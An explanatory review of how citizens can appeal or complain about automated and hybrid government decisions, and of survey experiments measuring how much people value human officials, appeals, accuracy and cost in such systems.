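# Human appeal and grievance routes for automated government decisions, and what citizens think of them

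## Automated public decisions and the ways to challenge them

Public bodies in many countries use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who receives a benefit, a permit, a visa or paid care. An automated decision is one that software makes about a person with no meaningful human involvement. In a hybrid decision, software and an official both take part, whether the official decides, approves or supervises. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. Most legal systems give that person some way to object, and governments often add other safeguards, such as an official who checks the software's results or a public account of how the software works. A safeguard can be judged by whether people say they want it, whether it makes a decision seem fairer to them, and whether it corrects wrong decisions. It can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

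An invented example can illustrate the terms. Ruth Daly works part-time in a school kitchen and applies for housing benefit. The scheme has an earnings limit of €1,500 a month and excludes one-off payments. Ruth earns €1,200 a month, but in the three months before her claim her employer also paid her €2,100 in back wages. The agency's software retrieves her payroll record, finds €5,700 over three months, calculates a monthly average of €1,900 and refuses the claim. No official looks at the case. The refusal letter gives income above the limit as the only reason.

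### Where a person can stand

*Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, lists several jobs software can do in a case like this. It can make the decision, recommend one, give officials commentary on law and policy, prepare a summary or first assessment, or gather facts by matching data from elsewhere. Ruth's claim went wrong at the fact-gathering stage, and an official given only the €1,900 figure would have refused her too.

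If the agency now wants a person in the process, it could let an official decide with the software's recommendation on the screen. It could keep the software's result but require an official to approve each letter before it is sent. It could send the letters by default and have officials supervise, stepping in when a case looks doubtful, for example because income jumped in a single quarter. Or it could leave the first decision to the software and involve a person only if Ruth appeals. In any of these arrangements, the official may or may not have the power of override, which is the power to replace the software's result.

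Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, mainly distinguish approval from supervision. An official whose approval is required for a decision is a "gate". A supervisor is a "switch", because decisions go out unless she acts. Rules that look similar can therefore produce different results when the official is off sick. Suppose the software would refuse an application. If it can proceed only once the official agrees, the applicant gets no letter, but if it can proceed unless she objects within an hour, the applicant gets a refusal.

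Neither position guarantees that the person in it will think about the decisions. Baum and Laux point out that an official who clicks "approve" on every case is still a gate but provides no oversight. A well-prepared supervisor may protect people better. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the trade-off. Approving each decision gives the strongest control, but it is slow and turns into rubber-stamping when volumes rise. Supervising exceptions is faster, but it depends on supervisors staying alert, and their attention fades. Managers can also review only the system's overall performance, which works at any volume but catches harm to individuals late. In Ruth's case, such a review might correct the treatment of back wages for next year's claimants but leave her own refusal in place.

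Human involvement in the first decision therefore covers everybody, including people who would never object, while human review on appeal covers only those who come forward. Many do not. The OECD's *Administrative justice as the interface between people and institutions* reports a 2016 British survey in which 45% of respondents had had a recent poor experience of a public service but only 22% had made a formal complaint. These figures are for complaints rather than appeals, but there is little reason to expect people to find appeals easier.

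On the other hand, an appeal brings in Ruth herself, with a payslip and an explanation, which the first decision did not. It can also bring in someone with no stake in the original result. Baum and Laux warn that a person who has to act for a process to work is badly placed to oversee it. Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, two academics quoted in *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021), drew the practical conclusion that the right to human review should apply even where a human made the final decision with AI assistance. They were contributing to Australia's 2019 consultation on AI ethics, in which a bank objected that a human who remakes a decision may bring in bias and produce results that nobody can reproduce.

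### The routes of challenge

An appeal is a request to review and change a particular decision. A grievance, or complaint, is a report of bad treatment or administration, and it need not ask for a different decision. Ruth wants the refusal reversed, so her request is an appeal. If the agency's helpline also cut her off four times, she has a grievance as well. A neighbour whose benefit arrived in full but five months late has grounds for a grievance but no decision to appeal.

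Names and powers differ from country to country. The table follows the common pattern, for which Australian guidance is unusually explicit.

| Route | Who may start it | What it can examine | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance to the agency | Anyone with a report of bad treatment, whatever the result of the claim | Delay, rudeness, missing reasons; in many cases the decision too | Nothing binding as a rule; the agency may apologise, explain or change its practice |
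| Internal review | The decision subject | Facts, law and policy | A new decision by the same public body |
| Tribunal | The decision subject, where a statute allows it, often after internal review | Facts, law and policy, afresh | Its own decision in place of the agency's |
| Court (judicial review) | A person whom the decision affects | Whether the agency acted lawfully | Usually that the decision falls and the agency decides again |
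| Ombudsperson | A person with a grievance; many ombudspersons can also act on their own initiative | How the public body behaved, and the system behind it | Usually nothing; the ombudsperson recommends and reports |

Internal review is a second look at a decision by the body that made it. In *Internal Review Systems and Administrative Justice*, Mullen (2021) gives the usual case for it, which is that it is easier to reach, quicker and cheaper than a tribunal or court, and should teach the agency to make better decisions the first time. Under the Queensland Department of Justice and Attorney-General's *Administrative Review Policy* (2018), a more senior person in the same department conducts the review, and agencies must consider internal review as the first step in every case. The policy also warns against adding several layers of internal review, which reduce the speed that justified the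 first one.

A tribunal is an independent body that a statute sets up to hear disputes. According to the Law Handbook SA, a South Australian legal guide, it can consider only the kinds of decision that a statute assigns to it, but it can review both the process and the merits of those decisions. The member who hears Ruth's case takes the agency's place and, according to the Queensland Law Handbook, may substitute a new decision for the old one. This is Ruth's strongest route, because the member can read the payslip, exclude the back wages and grant the benefit.

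Judicial review is narrower because the court considers only whether the agency acted lawfully, and a wrong figure alone may not make a decision unlawful. If the court quashes Ruth's refusal because the agency should have let her comment first, the agency can invite her comments, read them and refuse her again. AustLII's *Types of review available for government decisions* warns of this and advises trying internal review or an appeal on the merits first.

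An ombudsperson is an independent public official who investigates complaints about government and can usually recommend action but not order it. The office can ask how many other people the same software has refused, which a tribunal hearing one case seldom does. In August 2025, according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on automatic cancellations of welfare payments that took no account of the job seeker's circumstances. The report contained recommendations for agencies but did not itself restore anyone's payment.

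### Contestability and recourse

Contestability is the degree to which a person affected by a decision can effectively challenge it, and a formal right to do so is only part of that. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions to the Australian consultation and assembled the steps that contributors thought necessary. The person has to know that a decision has been made and that they may contest it. They also need some explanation, a clear way to request a review, the review itself and a new outcome. Some contributors treated contestability as a principle in itself, and others as a means to fairness or accountability. Most envisaged the same review processes that already exist for human decisions.

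Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestability. Recourse assumes that the decision is valid and shows the person how to get another result by changing her circumstances, while contestability starts from the possibility that the decision is wrong. Ruth's letter might add that a monthly income under €1,500 would have led to a grant. That advice could help someone who can cut her hours, but Ruth already earns less than €1,500 and needs to know that the file shows €1,900.

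Their definitions start with *y*, the fact that the agency wants to know, which is 1 if Ruth qualifies and 0 if she does not. The normatively correct decision equals *y*. Agencies often cannot observe *y*, so they work from features *x*, such as income, and decide "yes" when the probability *p(x)* exceeds a threshold *τ*, which reflects how much risk of error they accept. A decision that follows this rule with the true features and the true probability is epistemically correct. The actual decision uses an estimated probability *p̂* and the features *x̃* in the file. It is normatively contestable if it differs from *y*, and epistemically contestable if it differs from what *p(x)* and *τ* would give. Under fixed benefit rules, the probability is 0 or 1. In fraud scoring or lending, it lies between the two, so an epistemically correct decision can still be wrong about the person.

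Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three kinds of evidence should overturn a decision by the decision-maker's own standards:

- false information in the file, which is Ruth's case;
- a conflict between models that the data support equally well, so that one would accept the person and another refuse her;
- facts about the person that the system left out and that would reverse the result.

The common explanation techniques mostly fall short of this. An explanation that clashes with common sense can show that a model makes mistakes in some cases similar to Ruth's, but not that it made one in hers.

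The framework is deliberately limited to holding decision-makers to their own rules, so a claimant who thinks a €1,500 limit is unjust has no case under it. Many of the Australian contributors wanted wider grounds for challenge, including the design of the system and its effect on whole groups, but some conceded that a person who has only their own letter will struggle to detect discrimination.

### Legitimacy and fair procedure

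Ruth may also simply accept the refusal. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and ought to be accepted. People can hold or lack this belief whether or not a decision is lawful or correct. Ruth could accept a mistaken refusal because she trusts the agency, while a man with €3,000 a month could reject a lawful and accurate one because no human being had read his form. A decision can also be correct but unlawful, as when an agency reaches the right answer by a procedure that the law forbids.

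Political scientists divide legitimacy into three forms, each of which has a perceived counterpart:

- Input legitimacy rests on the say that citizens have, through elections or other participation, in what government does and by which criteria.
- Throughput legitimacy rests on how open, accountable and efficient the process is that turns those criteria into decisions.
- Output legitimacy rests on whether the decisions work, that is, whether they solve the problem that they are meant to solve.

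Procedural justice is the fairness of how a decision is made, rather than of its outcome. It is close to throughput legitimacy, but covers how the person is treated as well as how the institution is run. The OECD lists openness, consistency and neutrality as qualities of fair decision-making, and respect, dignity and voice (the chance to put one's case) as qualities of fair treatment. People care about these qualities for reasons beyond their chance of winning. A procedure can have them without people noticing, and an agency can also create the appearance of them. For example, a courteous interview with an official who has no power to change the result may make a claimant feel more fairly treated but leave her without the money.

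### How researchers measure what people want

Much of the evidence on public attitudes comes from survey experiments. In one type, the vignette experiment, respondents read a short description of a situation, such as a benefit office that uses software, and judge it. Researchers randomly vary details of the description, such as whether the office offers an appeal. Because respondents are assigned to versions at random, a difference in the average answers shows the effect of that detail.

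A conjoint experiment varies many features at once, usually in a table with two options side by side. In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked UK residents to choose between systems for processing visas or parking permits. The share of human involvement and the presence of an appeal were separate features, alongside accuracy, cost, transparency, data sharing and the role of private companies. The team measured acceptance and perceived procedural fairness separately, so a feature could affect only one of them.

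The usual result is an average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that respondents choose an option when one of its features changes. If respondents pick systems with an appeal 58% of the time and systems without one 42% of the time, the AMCE of an appeal is 16 percentage points.

A 58% choice rate does not show that 58% of people approve of the system. When respondents must pick one of two options, the average choice rate is one-half by construction, as Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) note in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*. It stays at one-half even if everybody dislikes both options. A positive AMCE also does not prove that most people want the feature. Suppose only one of the two systems allows appeals. If 40% of respondents always choose that system, and the other 60% lean mildly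 against appeals and choose it four times in ten, it is chosen 64% of the time.

An AMCE, the average effect of one feature, also depends on how the researchers randomised the other features, as Pickett (2025) stresses in *Invalidating FS Experiments Is Bad Practice*. If an appeal added 24 points for an inaccurate system and 8 for an accurate one, an experiment with equal numbers of each would yield an average of 16. With nine accurate systems in ten and the same two effects, the average would fall to about 10.

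People may respond to a refusal described in a survey differently from how they would respond to a real one. The most encouraging test comes from Switzerland, where some municipalities used to vote on individual citizenship applications, using leaflets that described each applicant. Hainmueller and colleagues showed similar invented profiles to 1,979 Swiss citizens and compared their answers with the real votes. In those votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were rejected 15 to 19 percentage points more often than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Estimates from the best survey design, a paired conjoint, were on average within 2 percentage points of the real effects, even though the survey took place more than ten years after the votes.

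But the Swiss voters were judging strangers, in secret and with almost no consequences for themselves. *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data* (Whiting and Ma, 2020) asked 1,897 rural residents in China about invented land disputes and about what people had done in real disputes of their own. The invented disputes led to clear overestimates of how many people take action, especially demanding steps such as petitioning the government or going to court. Results from the invented and real disputes also differed on whether legal knowledge and political connections matter.

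Neither study concerned automated decisions, but asking people which permit system a country should adopt resembles the Swiss vote, so their answers are probably a somewhat reliable guide to the features people favour. Asking people whether they would appeal against a refusal is much closer to the Chinese case. Respondents who say they would appeal have not lost any rent money and do not have to fill in a form by the end of the month.

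## How much people prefer a human in the decision

In surveys, people usually rate a government decision process that includes an official above one that software runs alone, but the size of that preference varies greatly between studies. In a British experiment, raising the official's share of the decision from nothing to three-quarters made respondents about 4 percentage points more likely to choose a visa system. In an experiment on illegal holiday rentals, giving an official the final decision raised fairness ratings by more than a point on a seven-point scale.

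The studies also make different comparisons. Some compare software with officials who work without it, which tests whether people object to automation at all. Others compare software alone with software plus an official, which tests whether adding the official helps. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the earlier research and found that most of it made the first comparison. In most of those studies, people thought the humans were fairer. Those studies don't show whether adding an official would make much difference for an agency that has already bought the software.

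### Human involvement against cost and accuracy

Horvath and colleagues ran their conjoint experiment in December 2019 with an online panel of 2,143 UK residents. Each respondent compared five pairs of systems for issuing work visas, then five pairs for issuing residents' parking permits. In the parking scenario, the council issued permits by location and had little discretion for a random half of the sample. For the other half, it issued them by need and caring responsibilities and had a great deal of discretion.

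The algorithm made 100%, 75%, 50% or 25% of the decision, depending on the system, so respondents could not choose a system in which humans made the whole decision. Even in the description of the 100% system, an administrator processed the application.

The table gives the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each change, in percentage points. Most estimates have a standard error of about one point.

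| Change in the system | Work visa | Parking by location | Parking by need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share rises from none to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human share rises from none to 50% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Human share rises from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Algorithm's accuracy rises from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost rises from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
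| Cost rises from £10 to £1,000 | −20 | not tested | not tested |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information about the algorithm | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Private developer instead of government | −5 | not tested | not tested |
| Agency no longer keeps and shares personal data | not tested | +7 | +8 |

Human involvement had a clear effect only for visas, where a 75% human share added 4 points. The evidence is weaker for the 3-point gain in location-based parking and the 4-point gain from a 25% human share in need-based parking, because both are significant only at the 10% level.

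Accuracy and cost mattered much more than human involvement, partly because the team chose wide ranges for them. An algorithm that is right 99% of the time makes one-twentieth as many mistakes as one that is right 80% of the time. But even the step from 80% to 90% affected visa choices twice as much as the largest step in human involvement. The cost results are harder to interpret because the paper describes the cost as a charge to the applicant in its list of features, but as a cost to government in its sample screen for the visa task. People may dislike a £100 fee more than £100 of public spending.

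Horvath and colleagues also expected an official to make up for a system's other faults. If respondents saw the official as someone who catches errors, the algorithm's accuracy should have mattered less when the official had a large share of the decision. The team found no such pattern. The main exception was for cost in location-based parking, where the penalty for a £100 permit was about 7 points smaller when the human share was 75%. Respondents seem to have treated human involvement as a separate, minor benefit rather than as protection against a bad algorithm.

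The effects on perceived fairness were even smaller. A 75% human share slightly raised the perceived fairness of the visa system, and the team detected no effect in either parking task. Accuracy and the chance to appeal raised both acceptance and perceived fairness in all three tasks.

Support for human involvement varied somewhat with how respondents preferred to use public services. Before the experiment, they said whether they would rather deal with an administrator or use an app. Among those who leaned towards personal contact, the share choosing a visa system rose from 47% when it had no human involvement to 54% when the human share was 75%. Those who leaned towards apps were largely indifferent to the level of human involvement. Knowledge of AI, measured with a short quiz, made no significant difference.

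### An official who makes the final decision

Yurrita and colleagues found a much larger effect. They first interviewed 21 people who let homes to tourists, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain, about a system that Amsterdam had proposed for ranking reports of illegal holiday rentals but had not put into use. Most interviewees were optimistic about the software, and 13 mentioned its capacity to process data. But 19 judged the decision-maker's competence partly by how much civil servants took part, and eight said civil servants could correct the software's errors. One pointed out that a database might hold an outdated licence.

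The team recruited 223 people from wealthy countries for the experiment through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. Each person read about only one version of the system. In the automated version, software assessed a reported property, and its result determined whether the owner received a warning letter. In the hybrid version, software screened the property, then a civil servant assessed the result and used their own judgement to decide whether to send the letter. The team also varied whether the software applied rules or calculated a probability, and whether it used public records or camera footage.

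Participants then rated the decision-maker on three qualities that organisational psychologists use to describe trustworthiness:

- ability, meaning the skills that the task requires;
- benevolence, meaning goodwill towards the person affected;
- integrity, meaning adherence to acceptable principles.

Participants rated the hybrid version higher than the automated one on ability, benevolence and integrity. The difference between versions accounted for about 32% of the variation in ability ratings, 18% in benevolence and 24% in integrity. The ability and benevolence results confirmed preregistered predictions, while the integrity result came from exploratory analysis. On a scale from −3 to +3, the average benevolence rating was −1.68 for the automated version and −0.49 for the hybrid, so participants still saw the hybrid as somewhat uncaring.

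Participants also rated the fairness of the whole process, and the hybrid scored 1.25 points higher. The team used mediation analysis to estimate how much of this gain passed through an intermediate step. Including the official raised perceived ability, and higher perceived ability went with higher perceived fairness. Multiplying these two relationships gives an indirect effect of 1.40 points for ability (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.77), which is enough to account for the entire gain. The same calculation for integrity gave 1.23 points, which also accounts for nearly all of it.

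The two figures cannot be added together, because the team estimated each route separately and people who think a decision-maker is able tend to think it is honest too. Their sum would be 2.63 points, more than twice the effect they are supposed to explain. When one model included all three qualities, each extra point of ability was associated with 0.42 more points of fairness, and each extra point of integrity with 0.63 more. Benevolence made no significant difference. On these figures, the official made the process seem fairer because participants expected competent and principled decisions, and much less because they expected sympathy.

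The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the 1.25-point gain. The researchers randomly assigned the decision-maker, but not participants' opinions of its ability. A participant who already found the process fair might have therefore rated the official as more competent. Participants also rated the three qualities and explained those ratings in writing before they rated fairness, which may have strengthened the connection between the two sets of ratings. The experiment had no version in which an official worked without software, so it cannot show whether participants would have preferred no algorithm at all.

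### Why other hybrid decisions gained less

Earlier comparisons of automated and hybrid decisions gave weaker results. Yurrita and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues (2020) found no significant difference in perceived fairness between software alone and software with a human supervising every decision. An earlier experiment on loans by Yurrita's group also found no significant difference when a human was given only the cases in which the software had low confidence.

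Nagtegaal (2021) found that combining software with a human decision-maker improved perceived fairness under some conditions, but later papers describe those conditions differently. According to Yurrita and colleagues, Nagtegaal found that this hybrid could raise perceived procedural justice in simple tasks, but that in complex tasks people preferred it only when they compared it side by side with a human decision-maker. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, report Nagtegaal's finding as being that people thought the hybrid fairer than either software or a human alone in complex situations. The two accounts are compatible if the second refers only to the side-by-side comparison.

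Yurrita and colleagues suggest that their effect was larger because their official made the decision, whereas the humans in most earlier studies supervised software that was already deciding. This is plausible, because a reader can easily imagine a supervisor who seldom intervenes, while a civil servant who decides whether to send a letter has an obvious job. Nagtegaal's results fit this explanation less well, because the human in those experiments also assessed the software's output before deciding, and the gain still depended on the task and the comparison. None of these experiments varied only the official's role.

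The kind of task may also matter. Homeowners may care more than loan applicants about who decides, because they cannot choose another city government, while a loan applicant can try another lender. However, visa and parking applicants cannot go to another authority either, and human involvement had only small effects on how the British respondents judged those systems.

How researchers presented the options probably explains some of the remaining gap. The British respondents saw the algorithm's accuracy, the cost and the right to appeal in the same table as the human share. The rental experiment did not vary accuracy, so its participants had to judge competence largely from who made the decision. If people value an official mainly as a sign of competence, as the ability ratings suggest, the official should matter less to them once they have an accuracy figure. An experiment could test this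 by varying both the official's role and the stated error rate in one scenario. Until one does, the 4-point effect is best read as a measure of how people trade human involvement against other features, and the 1.25-point effect as a measure of how they react to it when they know little else.

### Faster services and the feeling of lost control

People can also welcome what software does for a service and still feel uneasy about it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed this in a factorial survey, a vignette experiment that varies several elements of a description. They analysed answers from 1,198 people in the UK, recruited through Prolific to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant read three scenarios, one each about tax returns, welfare claims and bail.

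Some scenarios described human officials. Others described an AI system and its benefits, and the rest added to that description a paragraph about one of three problems: the state had become dependent on the system, nobody could understand its decisions, or citizens could hardly challenge them.

Participants who read only about the benefits trusted the government more than those who read about human officials (3.71 versus 3.21 on average), and this was true in all three policy areas. But they also felt a greater loss of control, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale.

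The scenarios described the AI system as faster and more consistent than the human welfare office, so the trust result does not show that people prefer software to an equally good official. The human office took four to six weeks to process a standard claim and sometimes decided inconsistently. The AI system took days, approved many simple claims within 24 hours and applied the criteria consistently. One of the two questions in the trust score asked whether the government could be trusted to make "quick and good decisions", so a faster service was likely to raise the score almost by definition.

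When participants read about a problem, trust fell below its level in the human scenarios, and the average feeling of lost control rose from 4.14 to between 5.36 and 5.43. Between 66% and 71% of these participants wanted the state to use less AI.

The paragraph about challenging decisions is especially relevant to hybrid systems. In the tax and welfare scenarios, an official still had to sign or approve every decision, but staff cuts had left too few people to check them, so most approvals were a formality. AI also handled the first stage of any objection. A human signature evidently did little to reassure participants who knew it was usually a formality. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of token approvals from that of the poor appeal process, and it had no scenario in which officials checked decisions properly or a person heard appeals.

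The language was also loaded. The tax scenario said that "an anonymous machine" made the important decisions, and one of the questions about control then asked whether "anonymous forces" made decisions that affected the participant's life. This similar wording may account for some of the increase. The direction of the result is credible, but a neutral description of the same problems might have produced a smaller change.

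### Decisions about policy

Governments can also use software to choose between policies, and these choices affect a whole society instead of one applicant. In the German experiment, Lünich and colleagues asked 1,205 people about choosing sites for wind turbines. In the hybrid version, AI proposed sites using technical and geographical data and information about local acceptance. In the human version, a citizens' council proposed them. In both versions, a regional authority had to approve the sites.

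On a five-point scale, respondents rated the human version 0.23 points higher for input legitimacy, meaning the say that citizens have in the decision. There was no significant difference in whether the process seemed fair and appropriate, whether it would achieve its goals, or whether respondents accepted the decision. These null results are fairly precise. For the fairness and appropriateness of the process, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to +0.11 points, so any difference is probably very small.

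The gap in participation is partly due to the citizens' council, which only the human version had. German planning does not routinely use such councils, so a comparison with the usual administrative procedure might have produced a smaller gap. The team also told half the respondents that energy supply was a matter of national security, to see whether an emergency would make them more willing to use AI, but this made no detectable difference.

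Lünich and colleagues largely reused the design of an earlier experiment on the European Union's annual budget, which had surveyed 572 members of a German volunteer panel. The earlier experiment had three versions: politicians decided alone, software decided alone, or politicians passed a budget that software had proposed. Respondents rated the software-only version lower than the politicians-only version on participation, fairness of the process, expected results and acceptance of the decision. The hybrid scored about a quarter of a point below the politicians-only version on participation and about the same on everything else. Participation scores were low even for the politicians-only version, which averaged 1.90 out of 5.

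In both experiments, people tolerated software that made proposals as long as accountable humans decided. This fits the rental results but is weaker evidence about individual cases. Citizens can reasonably expect a say in where turbines go, but Ruth Daly, the housing-benefit claimant whose back wages the software counted as regular income, just needs someone to read her payslip. Neither experiment tested a case like hers.

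People are more hostile to AI in politics when asked about it in general than when asked about these scenarios. Lünich and colleagues cite a German survey in which only about 15% of respondents favoured using AI in political decisions. They suggest that people become more pragmatic when they judge a particular system built for a particular task.

### Low-trust countries and changing attitudes

All the experiments described in detail so far used respondents from wealthy countries. It would be useful to know whether an official reassures people who distrust officials. *Rebuilding Trust in Fragile Democracies* (Perera, 2025) states that Sri Lankans tend to have more confidence in algorithmic decisions when a human, such as a grievance officer, mediates, but the evidence for this is thin.

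The paper makes this claim in its introduction, before presenting any findings, and cites a 2023 paper whose title concerns public awareness and use of online government services. Perera interviewed 30 citizens, 10 public officials and 5 government technologists between March and May 2025. A demand for human accountability came up in 35 of the 45 interviews. The interviews did not measure trust in different systems. They also did not compare people who had access to a grievance officer with people who did not, which would hardly have been possible because Sri Lanka's digital services had no such officers.

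Many interviewees wanted someone to talk to. One citizen had applied for a benefit online and received only the word "ineligible", with no explanation or contact person. A mother in Colombo said that a machine did not know her struggles, but an officer could listen. Interviewees also supported local ombudspersons and public explanations of how the systems work.

The interviewees did not necessarily trust the officials they were asking for. Distrust of institutions came up in 37 of the 45 interviews, and a farmer from Batticaloa suspected that someone was secretly controlling the supposedly automatic decisions. A person with that suspicion might expect either help or political interference from an official. Interviews took place in Sinhala or English, although Batticaloa is mainly Tamil-speaking, so the study probably missed some of the people with most reason to distrust the state.

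Perera notes a shortage of research on how citizens in South Asia see these systems. Applying the British or German results there would be guesswork. Low trust in government could raise the demand for a human, because people want someone to hold responsible, or lower it, because they expect favouritism. Average results can also hide differences within a country, such as those between people who claim benefits and people who do not.

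The evidence is also limited by its age. The budget and permit experiments date from 2019. The wind-power study appeared in 2026, but its respondents answered in July and August 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Many more people have used AI since then, and it is unclear whether that experience strengthens or weakens their preference for a human in the decision. In the permit experiment, people who liked using apps cared less about human involvement in visas, which suggests that familiarity might weaken the preference. But those who knew more about AI did not differ significantly from the rest. The wind-power respondents who trusted AI more also rated the hybrid process more favourably, so the effect of experience may depend on whether it makes people trust AI more or less.

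### Where people prefer the machine

Better performance is the clearest reason to prefer an algorithm. In the visa task of Horvath and colleagues, raising the algorithm's accuracy from 80% to 99% increased a system's average chance of selection by 18 points, while raising the human share from none to 75% increased it by 4. The team found little sign that the two effects depended on each other, so it is reasonable to add them. On that assumption, a fully algorithmic system with 99% accuracy would beat a mostly human one with an 80% accurate algorithm by about 14 points. Many respondents would apparently give up the human official for a system that makes fewer mistakes, at least when they can see the accuracy figures and believe them.

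In the need-based parking task, respondents saw no benefit in giving officials more than a 25% share of the decision, but they did not clearly prefer to exclude them. A 25% human share added 4 points compared with none, and shares of 50% and 75% added only 1 point each, which is not a significant change. Horvath and colleagues conclude that respondents preferred to limit human involvement to 25%, which is a stronger claim than these estimates support. Human involvement had no significant effect on fairness ratings at any level.

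Respondents wanted no more human involvement in judging need and caring responsibilities than in checking an address. This is surprising, because the first task seems to call for more human judgement. One possible reason is that a council officer with wide discretion can favour some neighbours over others, while an algorithm at least appears to treat them alike. The experiment did not ask respondents for their reasons, so this is a guess.

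In Ingrams and colleagues' (2022) study of the US tax authority, which Lünich and colleagues summarise, people saw AI as more competent than human decision-makers but saw human decisions as more sincere and benevolent.

People do not consistently prefer either a human or an automated decision when the stakes are high. Lünich and colleagues cite work by Araujo and colleagues (2020) in which people judged automated decisions fairer than human ones in high-impact areas of health and justice. They also cite Nagtegaal's finding that people thought humans fairer than algorithms in complex decisions, because humans could adapt to unusual circumstances. These findings conflict when a decision is both important and complex, as a disputed disability claim often is.

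## Why people want a human reviewer, and what kind of review they choose

When software refuses someone's application, they may want a person to review it because a person might find a mistake, be open to persuasion, or be able to allow for something unusual that the software has no field for. Some people also feel that a decision about their life deserves a human being's attention, whatever the result.

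These reasons call for different kinds of review. If Ruth Daly only wants the agency to correct her income figure, a second program that separates regular wages from back wages would be enough, and might be faster than an official. She needs a conversation if she wants someone she can persuade, and an official who takes her seriously if she wants respect. An agency that knows only that claimants like human review cannot tell which kind it has to provide.

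### Control, correction and standing

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) start from two older explanations of why people value procedures. One, from John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's *Procedural Justice* (1975), is that people value a procedure for the control it gives them over the outcome. Someone in a dispute, for example, wants to present evidence because it may win the case. On this view, people should care little about a procedure that cannot affect the result.

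Allan Lind and Tom Tyler, in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988), put more weight on social standing. People learn from how an authority treats them whether it respects them and thinks they are worth hearing. A fair hearing can therefore be valuable even to someone who loses.

Gerald Leventhal's 1980 account is broader than either. He listed several standards by which people judge a procedure, including consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias and correctability (a way to change wrong decisions). An appeal mainly provides correctability. People who use all of these standards might object to a biased process even if it allows appeals, or accept a consistent process without them.

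The control explanation does not easily account for a finding by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), cited by Wang and colleagues, that a chance to speak raised people's fairness judgements even when it came too late to change the decision. Similarly, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the permitted adjustment was too small to improve the forecasts much. They apparently cared more about having some control than about how much they had.

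These results suggest that a good fairness rating does not prove a review works, since a public body could earn better ratings by inviting comments after it has made its decision.

### Whether errors make an appeal more valuable

Most appeals offer both a correction and a hearing, so their popularity doesn't show which of the two people want. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by varying how often a system makes mistakes. If people want an appeal because it can reverse a wrongful rejection, they should want it more when the system makes many of them. If they want it for the respect a hearing conveys, the error rate should matter little.

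The team recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States through Prolific and registered its predictions in June 2026, before examining the data. Three-quarters of the respondents said that AI had evaluated them before. Each person in this conjoint experiment saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose the system in each pair that they would prefer to face.

The AI either decided alone, made suggestions to a human who decided, or screened applicants before a human decided among those who passed. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They could also offer a meaningful explanation, a human re-review after a rejection (the appeal), a human evaluation from the outset (the opt-out) and an independent audit for bias. The team randomised each feature independently.

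The table gives the AMCE of each change, in percentage points.

| Change in the hiring system | Effect on choice |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| Appeal | +15.6 |
| Opt-out | +12.9 |
| Explanation | +12.8 |
| Independent bias audit | +6.8 |

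These job seekers valued having a human decision-maker about as much as eliminating two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. About 77% of respondents chose systems with a human at a higher rate than systems without one, though this figure is rough because each person made only eight choices.

This result counts against one explanation for the gap between the British permit experiment and the holiday-rental experiment, that people care less about having an official involved once they have an accuracy figure. The job seekers saw an error rate and still put great weight on the human. But the screen did not make clear whether that rate covered the human's decisions as well as the AI's, so some respondents may have expected the human to catch some of the errors.

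To find out whether the appeal gained value as errors rose, the team used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that any change is small. An ordinary significance test can miss a change because the sample is too small, so failing to find one doesn't show that there is none. The researchers decided in advance to treat a change of up to 5 percentage points in either direction as negligible. They then estimated the change and checked whether its whole 90% confidence interval lay between −5 and +5.

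When wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, the effect of an appeal changed by 0.1 points, with an interval from −2.0 to +2.2. This change would have passed even with a limit of 3 points. The effect rose by 0.5 points for the opt-out, 1.0 for an explanation and 1.2 for the audit, and all three changes passed with a limit of 5 points.

These results are far from what we would expect if people valued appeals only for correcting errors. Out of 100 qualified applicants, the better system wrongly rejects 10 and the worse one 30. If appeals succeed equally often in both, they can help three times as many people in the worse system. At the 10% error rate, an appeal raised a system's chance of being chosen by 15 points. If that effect grew in proportion to the number of people an appeal could help, it would be about 45 points at the 30% error rate. The actual increase was at most 2 points, a gap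 that remains large even though choice rates need not scale proportionally.

Human involvement was the exception. The error-correction account predicts that the effect of human involvement would grow with the error rate, but it showed no sign of increasing. The effect was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate and 28.9 at 20%, then fell to 23.9 at 30%. This decline was not significant in a different statistical model, so Wang and colleagues do not conclude that people want a human less when a system is worse.

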